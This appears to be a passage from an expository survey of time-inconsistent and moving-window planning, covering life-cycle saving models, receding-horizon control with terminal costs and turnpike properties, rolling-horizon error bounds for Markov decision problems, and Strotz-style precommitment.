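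Adding an option can leave a naive agent worse off. Suppose the only task costs 2 and brings 0.5 a day. A fully naive person with the same β and δ does it at once, because she values doing it today at 42.6 and doing it tomorrow at 42.3. Now add the larger task from before. She drops the small task because the large one has the higher long-run value, plans to start tomorrow, and ends up doing neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of an employee who would join a pension plan with a single fund but keeps postponing the choice among many. The agent facing the growing prize similarly turns down a good option for a better one that it never takes, even though it has no present bias.

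Economists who modelled inconsistent savers mostly assumed full sophistication, meaning that savers correctly foresee their changes of mind. Tyson traces this habit to a 1997 article and argues that the assumption became standard largely because people described it as standard. He thinks experiments should decide between this assumption and the naive one, that savers don't foresee those changes.

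### Saving with a window that slides

Retirement saving is a natural place for economists to look for moving windows, since retirement is decades away. In *Short-term planning and the life-cycle consumption puzzle*, Caliendo and Aadland (2004) built what they believed to be the first life-cycle model with a moving window. The journal version (Caliendo and Aadland, 2007) has the same title.

They wanted to explain why consumption in household data has a hump, rising until the age of about 45 to 50 and then declining. In standard theory, if a person plans for her whole life and faces a constant interest rate, her consumption either rises steadily or falls steadily throughout.

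Their saver works from date 0 to date T at a constant wage w, and at every moment she looks x years ahead. Her savings are k. They earn interest at rate r, and she discounts utility at the ordinary exponential rate ρ. At date t₀, while retirement is still out of view, she maximises

∫ e^(−ρ(t−t₀)) · c(t)^(1−φ)/(1−φ) dt, from t₀ to t₀ + x

subject to k′(t) = r·k(t) + w − c(t), with k(t₀) given and k(t₀ + x) = 0. The last condition means that she intends to have spent everything by the end of the window. The parameter φ measures how strongly she prefers even consumption.

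Her best plan has consumption growing at the rate g = (r − ρ)/φ. The present value of this consumption must equal her savings plus the present value of the wages she can see:

c(t₀) · (1 − e^(−(r−g)x))/(r − g) = k(t₀) + w · (1 − e^(−rx))/r

She follows the plan only for an instant, so c(t₀) is the only part of it that she carries out. But t₀ could be any date before retirement comes into view. Actual consumption at every such date t is therefore

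c(t) = m · [k(t) + w · (1 − e^(−rx))/r], where m = (r − g)/(1 − e^(−(r−g)x))

She consumes a fixed share m of the wealth inside her window. Substituting this consumption into the equation for k′ and starting from zero savings gives her actual savings path. When retirement is less than x years away, m stays the same, but the window holds only T − t years of wages, so T − t replaces x in the wage term.

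Caliendo and Aadland set r = 6%, ρ = 3%, w = $40,000, φ = 1.5 and T = 40 years, from age 25 to 65, so planned consumption grows by 2% a year. The ratios and the wealth at 65 in the table are their results. The other rows come from applying the formula to their parameters. The formula also reproduces their results to within 1%.

| | 10-year window | 15-year window | 20-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
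| Consumption at 25 | $36,500 | $35,100 | $33,800 |
| Age at the peak | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Consumption at the peak | $42,300 | $42,900 | $41,700 |
| Ratio of peak to initial consumption | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Consumption at 65 | $22,900 | $27,900 | $32,400 |
| Wealth at 65 | $190,000 | $315,000 | $445,000 |

For comparison, a saver with the same parameters who planned at 25 for her whole life and expected to die at 80 would consume $27,300 in the first year. Her consumption would rise by 2% every year, and she would retire with about $685,000.

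Consumption follows a hump because the new dates entering the window include a wage at first but not later. While the saver is young, each new date adds a wage of $40,000. With the ten-year window, her first plan has her consuming about $44,600 at its far end, so the new date adds somewhat more spending than income. She trims her plan, and her consumption grows by about 1.2% a year at first instead of the planned 2%. Once the window reaches retirement, new dates add no wage. She then cuts consumption by about 6% a year for ten years with the ten-year window, and by about 1.3% a year for twenty years with the twenty-year window.

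The window explains only the falling side of this hump. In the model, consumption rises early on because the interest rate exceeds the saver's discount rate, and it would rise for the same reason if she had full foresight. If the two rates were equal, g would be zero and she would spend exactly her wage until retirement entered the window, so consumption would be flat and then fall.

A window can also produce the rising side if wages change with age. Tyson's example is a life of 100 years without interest or discounting, in which income rises to a peak at year 50 and then falls. A planner with full foresight borrows early and consumes the same amount every year. A planner with a short window cannot see the better-paid years ahead, so its consumption rises and falls with income and is level only once the window reaches the end of life.

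Caliendo and Aadland find ratios of peak to initial consumption that, for all three windows, fall between two estimates from household data, 1.1 and 1.34. This is weak support, because when every window tried fits, the comparison cannot show which one is right, or whether any is. The age at the peak is more informative, because in the model it always equals the retirement age minus the length of the window. A peak between 45 and 50 therefore implies a window of 15 to 20 years.

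### How far ahead households say they plan

Most households report shorter horizons than that. Caliendo and Aadland cite Annamaria Lusardi's 1999 analysis of the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. About 9% of households said they planned about a year ahead, 35% a few years, 32% five to ten years, and 8% more than ten years. When Caliendo and Aadland used these shares in their model, they again found a pronounced hump, but it peaked a few years later than with an equal mix of 10-, 15- and 20-year windows.

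The shortest horizons fit worst if taken literally. With a three-year window, the model's saver would not begin to cut back until 62 and would retire with about $47,000. But a person who tells an interviewer that she plans "a few years" ahead may mean only that she budgets in detail that far, and she may still pay into a pension. The model assumes that years beyond the window have no weight in her decisions, but her survey answer does not show this.

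Caliendo and Aadland also collect findings about retirement itself. About a third of people aged 51 to 61 had not begun to think about it. In a separate 1999 survey, a third of workers were saving nothing for retirement, and they usually explained that they had plenty of time left. People near retirement often said that they should have started saving earlier, and those who had started later regretted it more. We would expect this regret from someone whose window reached retirement late, although a person with weak self-control would feel it too.

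Households that plan more also hold more wealth. A 2003 study by Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy concluded that this is because planning leads to wealth, not because wealth gives people more reason to plan. The study also found that a household's propensity to plan was unrelated to its discount factor. Lusardi found that planning predicted wealth even after she controlled for impatience. These findings are the best reasons in this literature for treating a short horizon as something other than heavy discounting.

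Researchers have suggested that people may plan over short horizons because they find it unpleasant to think about old age or lack the financial knowledge that a long plan requires. Lusardi stressed the time it takes to understand pension rules, and found signs that people learn from what happens to their older siblings and parents. If the problem is instead a lack of willpower, a saver may willingly commit part of her future pay rises to savings, as many low savers did in the Save More Tomorrow scheme.

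### Models in which households choose the horizon

If planning is unpleasant or takes effort, an agent must also decide how far ahead to plan. In *To Plan, or Not to Plan?*, Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani (2022) model households that choose their planning horizon again each year. Utility in each period is ln c − A·h, where c is consumption, h is the number of years in the plan, and A is the utility lost for each year planned. Adding a year to the plan lets the household count that year's income, but it must then spread its resources over one more year and lose more utility to planning. As in the fixed-window model, households don't foresee that they will revise their plans.

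A household therefore wants to include years of high income in its plan, but not years of retirement. Cottle Hunt and colleagues simulate households that enter the model at 25, retire at 65 and die at 80. The average young household plans about 25 years ahead. From its mid-30s to its mid-40s, it plans exactly up to retirement, so its horizon shortens by a year every year. The end date stays fixed during that decade instead of moving forward, so the household keeps to its plans. It begins to include retirement only in its mid-40s.

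The effect on saving is large, though Cottle Hunt and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for it. In the abstract, they report that the average household reaches retirement with just over half the wealth it would have had by always planning for its whole life. In the results, they report that a household that plans for its whole life has 45% more wealth than the average household, which would put the average household at about 69% of the whole-life planner's wealth. On either figure, households that are free to plan further ahead choose a horizon that leaves them much poorer at 65.

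In the model, young college graduates, whose incomes rise steeply, plan 29 years ahead, compared with 24 years for high-school graduates and 22 for people who did not finish high school. The ratio of wealth to income at retirement rises with education, though less steeply than in American data. In both the standard model and one with a fixed 20-year window, the ratio falls with education. This difference is one of the few ways to distinguish a chosen horizon from a fixed one, since the two produce similar paths of average consumption.

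The distinction matters for policy. Several models with fixed short windows imply that a public pension can make people better off, because it provides retirement income for people who don't look ahead. In Cottle Hunt and colleagues' simulations, however, a pension funded by current workers lowers welfare, partly because its return is lower than that on private savings. Households also plan less when young, because the pension tax reduces the benefit of including their best-paid years in the plan.

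The household in this model compares plans of different lengths by adding up the utility in each, so a longer plan has more terms in its sum. Whether an extra term raises the sum depends on the level of ln c, and so on the units of consumption. These units don't affect the household's choice when the window is fixed, but here they can change which horizon it prefers. Cottle Hunt and colleagues chose A so that average consumption would peak at age 45, as it does in the data, so the age of the peak is not evidence for the model.

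### Rival explanations of the hump

Economists had explained the hump in other ways before anyone tried a moving window. People who are unsure of their future income save as a precaution when young. Young people may also be unable to borrow against later earnings, and families spend more while they have children at home. Other models add an uncertain lifespan, bequests or a choice of working hours. Caliendo and Aadland left these explanations out so that the window would be the only possible cause of the hump in their model, but did not claim to refute them. Their result shows that a window can produce a hump, but not how much of the observed hump it explains.

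Limits on borrowing are especially hard to distinguish from a short window, because both make young people's consumption follow their income. In another of Tyson's examples, a naive saver who looks ahead to the end of life but cannot borrow spends exactly what he earns until about age 30. He then builds up a larger fund than he would have if he could borrow.

Present bias is the closest alternative to the moving window, since it also makes savers revise their plans. Feigenbaum and Raei (2023), in *How the Future Shapes Consumption with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, identified which discount weights can produce a hump in consumption. They found that present bias often produces one but is not sufficient, because the weights must meet a stronger condition. Tyson shows that a hyperbolic discount function does not by itself imply low saving. In his cake problem, a more strongly hyperbolic function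 leads to later consumption because it gives the distant future more weight overall. In a model where people choose when to retire, Findley and Caliendo, in *Time Inconsistency and Retirement Choice*, find that naive hyperbolic discounters may start saving much earlier than exponential ones. A late start to saving is therefore poor evidence for hyperbolic discounting.

Laboratory experiments can remove many of the rival causes, since the experimenter fixes the length of the "life" and the income in every period. In *Lifecyle Retirement Planning*, Duffy and Li (2016) gave some subjects an income that dropped in retirement, others a constant income, and others a single lump sum at the start. Lifetime income had the same present value in every case, so the best consumption path was also the same. Subjects generally consumed too much relative to that path, whatever their income profile. Uncertain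 income and growing families cannot explain this, but a short window or simple impatience could.

Heavy discounting can have the same effect as a finite window in macroeconomic models too. Lustenhouwer (2023), in *The Effects of Fiscal Policy When Planning Horizons are Finite*, studies households that consider their wealth only within a finite horizon. They treat government debt as an addition to their wealth because their plans do not cover the whole future path of that wealth. The same effect arises in an older class of models where households see the whole future but discount it more heavily.

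Average consumption by age therefore cannot show whether people plan over a moving window, since too many other mechanisms produce the same curve. Data on individuals could help distinguish between them. If people do plan over a moving window, those who report a longer horizon should reach their peak consumption earlier, and a change in the retirement age should shift the peak by the same number of years. An explanation based on the cost of raising children gives no reason to expect either.

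## Receding-horizon control: when re-planning does no harm

Engineers build naive agents on purpose. In model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, a controller re-plans at every step without accounting for its later re-planning. As Grüne recounts in *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (2013), the Soviet engineer Propoi first described the method in 1963, and others reinvented it several times that decade. Computers were too slow for it until the 1970s, when chemical plants, whose processes change slowly, began to use it successfully. It is now one of the most popular modern control methods in industry, although its moving window fails the consistency test.

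The controller repeats three steps:

1. Measure the present state x of the plant, such as its temperatures and pressures.
2. Find the controls u(0), …, u(H−1) that minimise ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(H−1), u(H−1)) + F(x(H)), using a model to predict the states and keeping to all limits on states and controls.
3. Apply u(0), wait for the next measurement and start again.

The stage cost ℓ is the cost of a single step, and usually grows with the distance from a desired operating point. The terminal cost F is the cost assigned to the state at the end of the window. F may be zero, which gives a plain moving-window objective.

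Engineers re-plan at every step because no model is exact, and new measurements let them correct errors that would accumulate under a fixed sequence of controls. The method also handles hard limits, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain point. Chen and Allgower (1998) trace its origin to attempts at computer control of processes with such limits, many interacting variables and uncertain behaviour. The window keeps the calculation small enough to finish before the next control is due. The alternative, working out the best control for every possible state in advance, is rarely practical when the state has more than a few variables.

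Most such plants run indefinitely, so the engineer really wants a low total cost over an unlimited future. The window only makes the problem easier to compute. Strotz's consumer is different, because his discount function describes what he wants on each date. An engineer can therefore judge re-planning by a standard that stays the same from step to step, and a departure from the plan is harmless if the total cost remains low. (Some processes, such as the production of a single batch, do end at a known time. The engineer can then use a fixed deadline, and the problem of inconsistency doesn't arise.)

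### A controller that never finishes its plan

Suppose the state of a system is a single number x, which should be zero. If the controller does nothing, x doubles at every step. A control u changes the next state to 2x + u, and each step costs x² + u². There is no terminal cost.

Write P_H · x² for the lowest possible cost over H steps from state x. With H steps to go, the controller chooses u to minimise

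x² + u² + P_{H−1} · (2x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −2P_{H−1} · x/(1 + P_{H−1}), next state = 2x/(1 + P_{H−1}), P_H = 1 + 4P_{H−1}/(1 + P_{H−1})

After P₀ = 0, the next four values are 1, 3, 4 and 4.2, and the sequence approaches 2 + √5, or about 4.236. An agent that re-plans with a window of H always has H steps left, so it multiplies the state by 2/(1 + P_{H−1}) at every step.

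| Window | Control applied | State multiplied by | Total cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Infinite |
| 2 | −x | 1 | Infinite |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5 | 4.333 |
| 4 | −1.6x | 0.4 | 4.238 |
| Unlimited | −1.618x | 0.382 | 4.236 |

With a window of 1, the controller applies no control, because a control would add to the cost now and affect only states outside the window. With a window of 2, starting from x = 1, it plans to apply −1 and then 0. The first control holds the state at 1, and the second is zero because it would affect only states outside the window. At the next step the state is still 1, so the controller makes the same plan again. It therefore applies −1 at every step and never carries out its plan to stop, at a cost of 2 per step forever.

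With a window of 3, the controller also departs from its plans. From x = 1 it plans the controls −1.5, −0.5 and 0, which would take the state to 0.5, keep it there for a step and let it return to 1. After the first step, it applies −0.75 instead of the planned −0.5. The state then halves at every step, and the total cost is only 2.3% above the optimum.

In this case the controller works because it changes its plan. If it carried out each three-step plan in full before making the next, the state would return to 1 after every third step and the total cost would be infinite. Over the first window alone, the original plan still has a lower cost than re-planning, 4.00 compared with 4.27, but it achieves this by leaving the state at 1, whereas re-planning leaves it at 0.125.

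Re-planning over a sliding window can destabilise a system that would settle if left alone. In 1960 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman warned that engineers often wrongly assumed that an optimal control law must be stable. For one system with two variables and a very small penalty on control, a controller with a five-step window makes the state grow by about 31% a step in the long run, while a seven-step window brings it slowly to rest.

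### Terminal costs and constraints

An engineer can make a short window safe by charging for the state in which the plan ends. Grüne credits the survey by Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), *Constrained model predictive control*, as probably the first to develop the necessary conditions systematically. The engineer chooses a set of permitted end states and a terminal cost F, and from every state x in the set there must be a permitted control u such that the next state, x′, is also in the set and

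F(x′) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u)

The terminal cost F(x) must therefore fall by at least the cost of the step. If it does, F(x) is at least the cost of bringing the system to rest from x.

This is enough because, after applying its first control, the controller can keep the rest of the old plan and add one more step that satisfies the condition. This extended plan costs no more than the old one minus the cost of the step just taken. The controller will choose a plan at least as good, so the cost of its current plan falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. The total cost it incurs can therefore never exceed the cost of the first plan. Its behaviour may differ from that plan, but every revision improves on a course of action that it could still have followed.

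In the example, a terminal cost f · x² satisfies the condition if f is at least 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. With f = 5, even a window of 1 is safe. The controller applies −5x/3, the state shrinks to a third at every step, and the total cost from x = 1 is 4.25. With f = 2 + √5, the terminal cost equals the cost of the best unlimited plan from that state on. The controller then behaves optimally and never revises its plan, because its objective in effect gives full weight to all later dates. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A terminal cost of 3x² fails it, but a window of 1 with this cost applies −1.5x and still halves the state at every step. The plain window of 3 applies the same control, because the minimum cost of its last two steps is also 3x², where x is the state at the start of those steps.

 

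A common alternative is to require every plan to end at the desired state. If plans in the example must reach zero in two steps, the controller at x = 1 plans to move to 1/3 and then to 0. After the first step it makes a new two-step plan and moves to 1/9 instead of 0. Like the plain controller with a window of 2, it never completes a plan on time, but its state shrinks to a third of its previous value at every step. Chen and Allgower combined a finite window with a quadratic terminal cost and a set of permitted end states, and called the result a quasi-infinite horizon.

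When the controls are limited, a controller may also enter a state from which no permitted plan exists. Suppose that u in the example must lie between −1 and 1. Once x exceeds 1, no permitted control can bring it back, since 2x − 1 is then larger than x. From x = 0.6, a controller with a window of 1 sets u to 0, and the state moves to 1.2. Requiring every plan to end between −1 and 1 prevents this, because a permitted control can keep any state in that range within it. Engineers call a controller recursively feasible if being able to solve its planning problem at one step guarantees that it can solve the problem at the next.

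Some recent designs derive the terminal cost from an existing policy. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) proves that, when costs are discounted by a factor γ per step, the controller's total cost in the long run is at most that of the guiding policy plus γ^H · d/(1 − γ), where d is a fixed allowance per step. Each step added to the window multiplies the possible excess by γ. Learning agents that cut off their returns after a few steps often add an estimate of the remaining reward for the same purpose.

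A controller can also plan only a few controls at a time but count their effects up to the end of the task. *ConicFlow* (2026) does this to steer generative models that turn noise into a finished sample over a fixed number of steps. At each step it plans the next H corrections and evaluates the finished sample. As in the proof for terminal costs, re-planning lets the controller choose one more correction than the old plan allowed, and an extra option cannot make the best plan worse. Errors from the short planning horizon therefore do not accumulate.

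An estimated terminal cost is rarely exact. In *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Hansson and Wahlberg (2026) examine how accurate it must be for an agent that tries to reach a goal in the shortest expected time. The agent chooses each action using an estimate of the time still needed afterwards. If the estimate is always off by less than half a step, the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually, and its expected time is finite. Hansson and Wahlberg also show that this half-step limit cannot be raised.

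Suppose an agent ten steps from the goal can stay put or move to a place nine steps away. If it underestimates the first distance by half a step and overestimates the second by half a step, both places seem to be 9.5 steps away, and the agent may stay put forever. If both errors are smaller than half a step, the nearer place looks better.

### Long windows and turnpikes

Without a terminal cost, the old argument breaks down, because adding a step to the end of a plan can only raise its cost. Grüne shows that a weaker condition is enough. Let V_H(x) be the lowest cost over the window from x. The controller is safe if, for some positive number η,

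V_H(next state) ≤ V_H(x) − η · ℓ(x, u)

The cost of the plan then falls at each step by at least a fraction η of the cost the controller incurs at that step. Summing over the steps shows that the controller's total cost is at most V_H(x)/η, which is no more than the optimal cost divided by η. In the example, the largest possible η is 0 for a window of 2, 0.92 for a window of 3 and 0.99 for a window of 4.

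An engineer usually cannot compute η directly but may know how expensive it is to control the system. Suppose that the best K-step cost from any state is at most B_K times the lowest possible cost of a single step there. Grüne gives the best value of η that these numbers alone can guarantee:

η = 1 − (B_H − 1) · Π(B_i − 1)/[Π B_i − Π(B_i − 1)], with each product running from i = 2 to H

If the B_K stay below some fixed limit, η approaches 1 as the window grows, so a long enough window is always safe and close to optimal. But the guarantee is conservative. In the example, where B_K equals P_K, the formula first gives a positive η at a window of 6, although a window of 3 is enough. The guaranteed cost is at most 13 times the optimum at a window of 6 and at most 1.4 times the optimum at 10. The actual cost is already only about 0.05% above the optimum at a window of 4.

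Long windows work well because their plans stop controlling the state only at the end, and the controller never reaches that part because it plans again after every step. With a window of 10, the plan from x = 1 brings the state below 0.01 in five steps and keeps it there. It lets the state double only in the last step, when controlling it would no longer improve the objective. A longer window moves that step further away and hardly changes the first control.

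Control theorists call this the turnpike property, after the fast toll road that a driver takes for most of a long journey. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), a survey, defines it as the tendency of optimal solutions over long periods to stay near a steady state for most of that time. Economists studying growth were among the first to look for it, and they proved several turnpike theorems in the 1960s. Researchers later used the property to prove that model predictive control converges.

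A short counting argument can often establish a turnpike, and *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Cooperation of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses one for groups of cooperating systems. In the example, the best plan from x = 1 costs less than 4.24 for any window length, and each step on which the state is at least 0.5 away from zero costs at least 0.25. The plan can therefore contain at most 16 such steps, even if the window is a thousand steps long.

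The growing-prize problem has no such turnpike, because the best plan always waits until the last step of the window and collects everything there. The agent re-plans before it reaches that step, so it never collects the prize.

Costs that look reasonable can also fail to produce a turnpike. *Turnpike Properties for Exploratory Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control with Indefinite Cost Functionals* (2026) gives an example that satisfies the standard conditions for a well-behaved problem on any finite period. Its optimal control always equals the state, and the state grows as e^(2t). This happens, for example, if the state changes at the rate x + u and the cost penalizes only the gap between u and x. Setting u = x then makes the cost zero, so minimizing the cost does not bring the state to rest.

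A window over past data can have a turnpike too. An engineer who cannot measure the state directly may estimate it from the most recent measurements, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. *Performance guarantees for optimization-based state estimation using turnpike properties* (2025) uses a turnpike to compare such an estimator with one that has unlimited data. For linear systems, the turnpike property follows from standard conditions on what the engineer can observe and influence. For nonlinear systems, the analysis is usually detailed and technical.

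### Error bounds when outcomes are random

Operations researchers studied the same method under the name rolling-horizon planning. They often work with Markov decision problems, in which an agent sees the present state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* calls rolling-horizon planning by far the most common way of planning in practice for problems without an end date.

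Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre (1990), in *Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes*, gave conditions under which the reward of such an agent approaches the optimum geometrically as its window grows, with the same error bound for every starting state. They extended earlier results for problems with finitely many states and actions, and simplified the proofs by using known properties of value iteration, a method that computes the best plan for one step, then two, and so on.

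The discounted case has a short proof when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let W_H(s) be the best expected reward over H steps from state s, discounted by γ per step. If r is the reward for the agent's first action and s′ the next state, then

W_H(s) = E[r + γ · W_{H−1}(s′)] ≤ E[r + γ · W_H(s′)]

The inequality holds because a further step cannot lower the best total when no reward is negative. Applying it again at each later step shows that W_H(s) is at most the agent's expected discounted reward over the first n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected value of its plan at that point. As n grows, this last term vanishes. The agent therefore earns at least as much in the long run as its first plan promised. The optimum without a window exceeds W_H(s) by at most the discounted value of all rewards after step H, so

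loss ≤ γ^H/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 and a window of 50, the loss is at most 0.05 out of a possible total of 10.

The proof also relies on discounting. If γ were 1, the value of the latest plan would not have to vanish, and an agent could hold an excellent plan at every step without ever collecting a reward, as happens with the growing prize.

The bound cannot be much better in general. Suppose an agent must make a permanent choice between a tiny reward now and a path that gives no reward for H steps and then 1 at every step. It takes the tiny reward and loses almost exactly γ^H/(1 − γ). Because it never changes its mind, this loss comes entirely from its short horizon rather than from inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) finds a worst-case loss of the same order for a related problem, in which an agent has exact forecasts for only the next K steps.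 In the hardest case, the information that shows which branch is better arrives just after the forecast ends. That agent values all future rewards, so its loss comes from missing information rather than a truncated objective.

Randomness can take the place of discounting if it makes the distant future depend little on present actions. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* measures this with a Doeblin coefficient, which reflects how much control the agent has over the future. The coefficient reduces the error much as a discount factor does, and for any fixed window the error goes to zero as the agent's control over the future decreases. Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre's results also cover agents that maximise average reward without discounting. *Value iteration and rolling plans for Markov control processes with unbounded rewards* (1993) bounds the error under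 suitable conditions even when rewards have no upper limit, but separately for each starting state.

### The cost of inconsistency by the first plan's standard

These results compare the agent with the best possible behaviour over an unlimited future. Lattimore and Hutter instead use the agent's weights from step 1 to measure its regret, which is the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what the agent goes on to do. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1.

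Their bound depends on how much the weights change. Let D(k, j) be the sum of |d(k, i) − d(j, i)| over all steps i from the later of k and j onwards. Choose any ε > 0, and let t be the first step at which the original plan has an expected value of at most ε left to collect. Then

regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t)

If the weights hardly change from step to step, the regret is small. Rounding errors in geometric weights, for example, cannot lead to disaster.

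To apply the bound to geometric weights with a cut-off at H, we first have to rescale them, which changes D but not the agent's choices. If every step gives date i the weight γ^(i−1) inside its window and 0 outside, the weights at steps k and k + 1 agree on every future date except the one that has just entered, so D(k, k+1) = γ^(k+H−1). The first plan has nothing left to collect after step H, so t is at most H + 1 and ε can be as small as we like. Adding up the terms gives

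regret ≤ 2γ^H · (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, this bound is 4.5 with a window of 10, 2.1 with a window of 20 and 0.1 with a window of 50. The first plan could be worth at most 6.5, 8.8 and 9.9 respectively. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that cutting off consistent weights makes little difference if the cut-off is far enough away. The rolling-horizon argument gives a tighter bound. The agent's total reward is at least the value of the first plan, so any shortfall inside the first window is at most the reward the agent receives after it. That later reward is at most γ^H/(1 − γ).

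For a flat window, each new date enters with a weight of 1, so every D(k, k+1) equals 1 and D(1, t) equals t − 1. The bound is then ε + 2(t − 1). But the first plan can collect at most t − 1 before step t and at most ε after that, so no agent could lose more than ε + t − 1. The bound therefore gives no information about a flat window, however long it is.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the general bound is nearly tight. In their example, the agent at step k gives a small weight δ to every later step before t and no weight to step k itself. It can start a stream of rewards close to 1 per step, and the rewards grow slightly with each step it waits. At step 1 it plans to wait once and then start. But at every later step it again gives the current reward no weight and prefers to wait once more, so it collects only one reward, near the end. Its regret is at least (t − 2)(1 − ε)δ, where ε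 is now a small number that sets the rewards, while the bound is (t + 1)δ. The weights change by only δ from one step to the next, but the agent loses nearly everything because the changes add up over t steps. Small changes in the weights are therefore safe only if their sum is small compared with the value at stake.

### Searching games to a fixed depth

A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead also has a moving window. Hutter calls this a naive truncation and notes that such programs usually add a heuristic reward at the last move of the search to estimate how good the position is. This estimate serves the same purpose as a terminal cost. The depth a program needs depends on the game, and an effective horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

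The estimate may be another reason, besides the reward structure of most games, why game programs rarely put things off forever, provided it reflects progress toward a win. If a program scores every won position the same and its search does not yet reach checkmate, it has no reason to prefer a move that brings checkmate closer. It may then move its pieces back and forth, like Hansson and Wahlberg's agent when its estimates are wrong by half a step. A score that is higher when fewer moves are needed to win would give the program a reason to finish the game.

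## Binding future choices in advance

An agent that foresees a change of mind can try to prevent it by making the later choice impossible or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz called this precommitment. A naive agent doesn't precommit because it doesn't expect to change its mind. The epigraph of Strotz's paper comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus wants his crew to tie him down and to add more ropes if he begs for release. In Strotz's view, it is rational for a man to drop yesterday's plan today and also to try to stop himself from dropping today's plan tomorrow, because each action serves the objective he has on the day he takes it.

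Strotz found many examples of precommitment in ordinary life. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. People joined Christmas clubs, which locked up small deposits until December, and bought insurance policies as a way of saving, despite the low returns. Actors hired firms to manage their money. He called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", with marriage as a possible exception. He also counted the worker who takes on a new debt as soon as he has paid off the last one. That worker commits his future income to a present pleasure, and we should expect him to try to default later, because a commitment that nobody ever regretted would have served no purpose.

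He thought the puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. People do not know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also pay to keep their options open. Suppose locking up some savings is worth 10 to a person if nothing unexpected happens, but costs her 50 if she needs the money in an emergency. The lock is worth having only if the chance of an emergency is below one in six.

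### What the cake eater would pay

The three-day cake involves no uncertainty, so we can work out what binding is worth. With her window of two days, the eater plans portions of (1/2, 1/2, 0) on day 1 but ends up eating (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Suppose that she foresees this. (Foresight alone does not help her, because with logarithmic utility half the cake is still her best first portion.) A friend offers to enforce her plan in return for part of the cake. If she keeps a share s, she eats s/2 on each of the first two days, and by her day 1 objective the offer is worth taking as long as

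2 ln(s/2) ≥ ln(1/2) + ln(1/4), so s² ≥ 1/2 and s ≥ 0.71

She would therefore give up to 29% of the cake to make day 2 follow the plan. If she gives the friend the full 29%, she eats about 35% on each of the first two days and leaves nothing for day 3. Once day 2 arrives, she would give up nearly all her remaining cake to escape the agreement, as long as she could keep a little for each of days 2 and 3.

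The table compares three paths under two objectives. Each entry is the size of the cake that would be as good as the path if the eater divided it in the best way for that objective.

| Path | Counting days 1 and 2 | Counting all three days equally |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced plan, free of charge: 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| No enforcement: 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Equal portions: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

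Judged over her whole life, the eater is better off if the friend doesn't enforce her plan. Changing her mind loses her the equivalent of only about 6% of the cake, while the commitment she would choose loses her all of it. That loss is total because utility is logarithmic. But if the utility of a portion c were √c and she ate the same portions, the enforced plan would still be worth only 0.67 of a cake over the three days, compared with 0.97 without enforcement.

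Commitment improves welfare more clearly for the growing prize than for the cake, where it does so only by the objective of day 1. Suppose an agent with a two-step window knows it will wait forever unless it takes 1/2 at step 1. It would sacrifice up to 1/6 for a device that makes it take the 2/3 at step 2. Compared with endless delay, this device is better by the objectives of steps 1 and 2 and no worse by any later objective, since an agent that waits forever receives nothing at later steps either.

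### Whose preferences count

Strotz doubted that anyone could say which day's preferences should prevail. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals", whose interests are as hard to compare as those of different people. He imagined a family of brothers living on the yearly income of an estate. Each brother cares about all of them, though not equally, and the oldest living brother decides how to divide the money. Everyone knows that one brother will die each year, the oldest first. The head of the family can set up an irrevocable trust or give extra to his favourites now, because they will be out of favour under his successor. An outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes has no obvious reason to side with the present head over the next one.

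Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, object that this view gives welfare analysis as many agents as there are decisions, so its verdicts are often ambiguous. Strotz himself suggested, "somewhat out of practical considerations", that a person is a good judge of how to divide things between dates that are all some way off. The Mr Smith of the mid-1950s could weigh 1960 against 1970 as well as anybody, so he should be free to bind himself as long as the binding started a couple of years later. Strotz's concern was with commitments that brought immediate pleasure but made the future worse.

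His rule suits the discount function he had in mind, which is steep at first and then levels out. A hyperbolic eater with κ = 1 who divides the cake ten days in advance plans portions of 36%, 33% and 31%, which is close to an equal split. But the rule fails for a moving window. If the eater with the two-day window must decide on day 0, before the cake arrives, her window covers only days 0 and 1, so she commits to eating the whole cake on day 1. Deciding earlier makes her choice worse because more of the relevant dates lie outside her window.

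The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could keep to a plan without ropes or penalties. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he described a resolute agent, which adopts a plan and later carries it out because it adopted it. His defence relies on cases where earlier and later selves both gain by cooperating. Portions of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 would be such a case for the cake eater. By the objectives of both day 1 and day 2, they are better than what she would otherwise eat, and day 3 gets the same quarter of the cake. A resolute eater could follow this path without paying anyone. Her day 1 plan is not such a case, because day 2 gains nothing from it.

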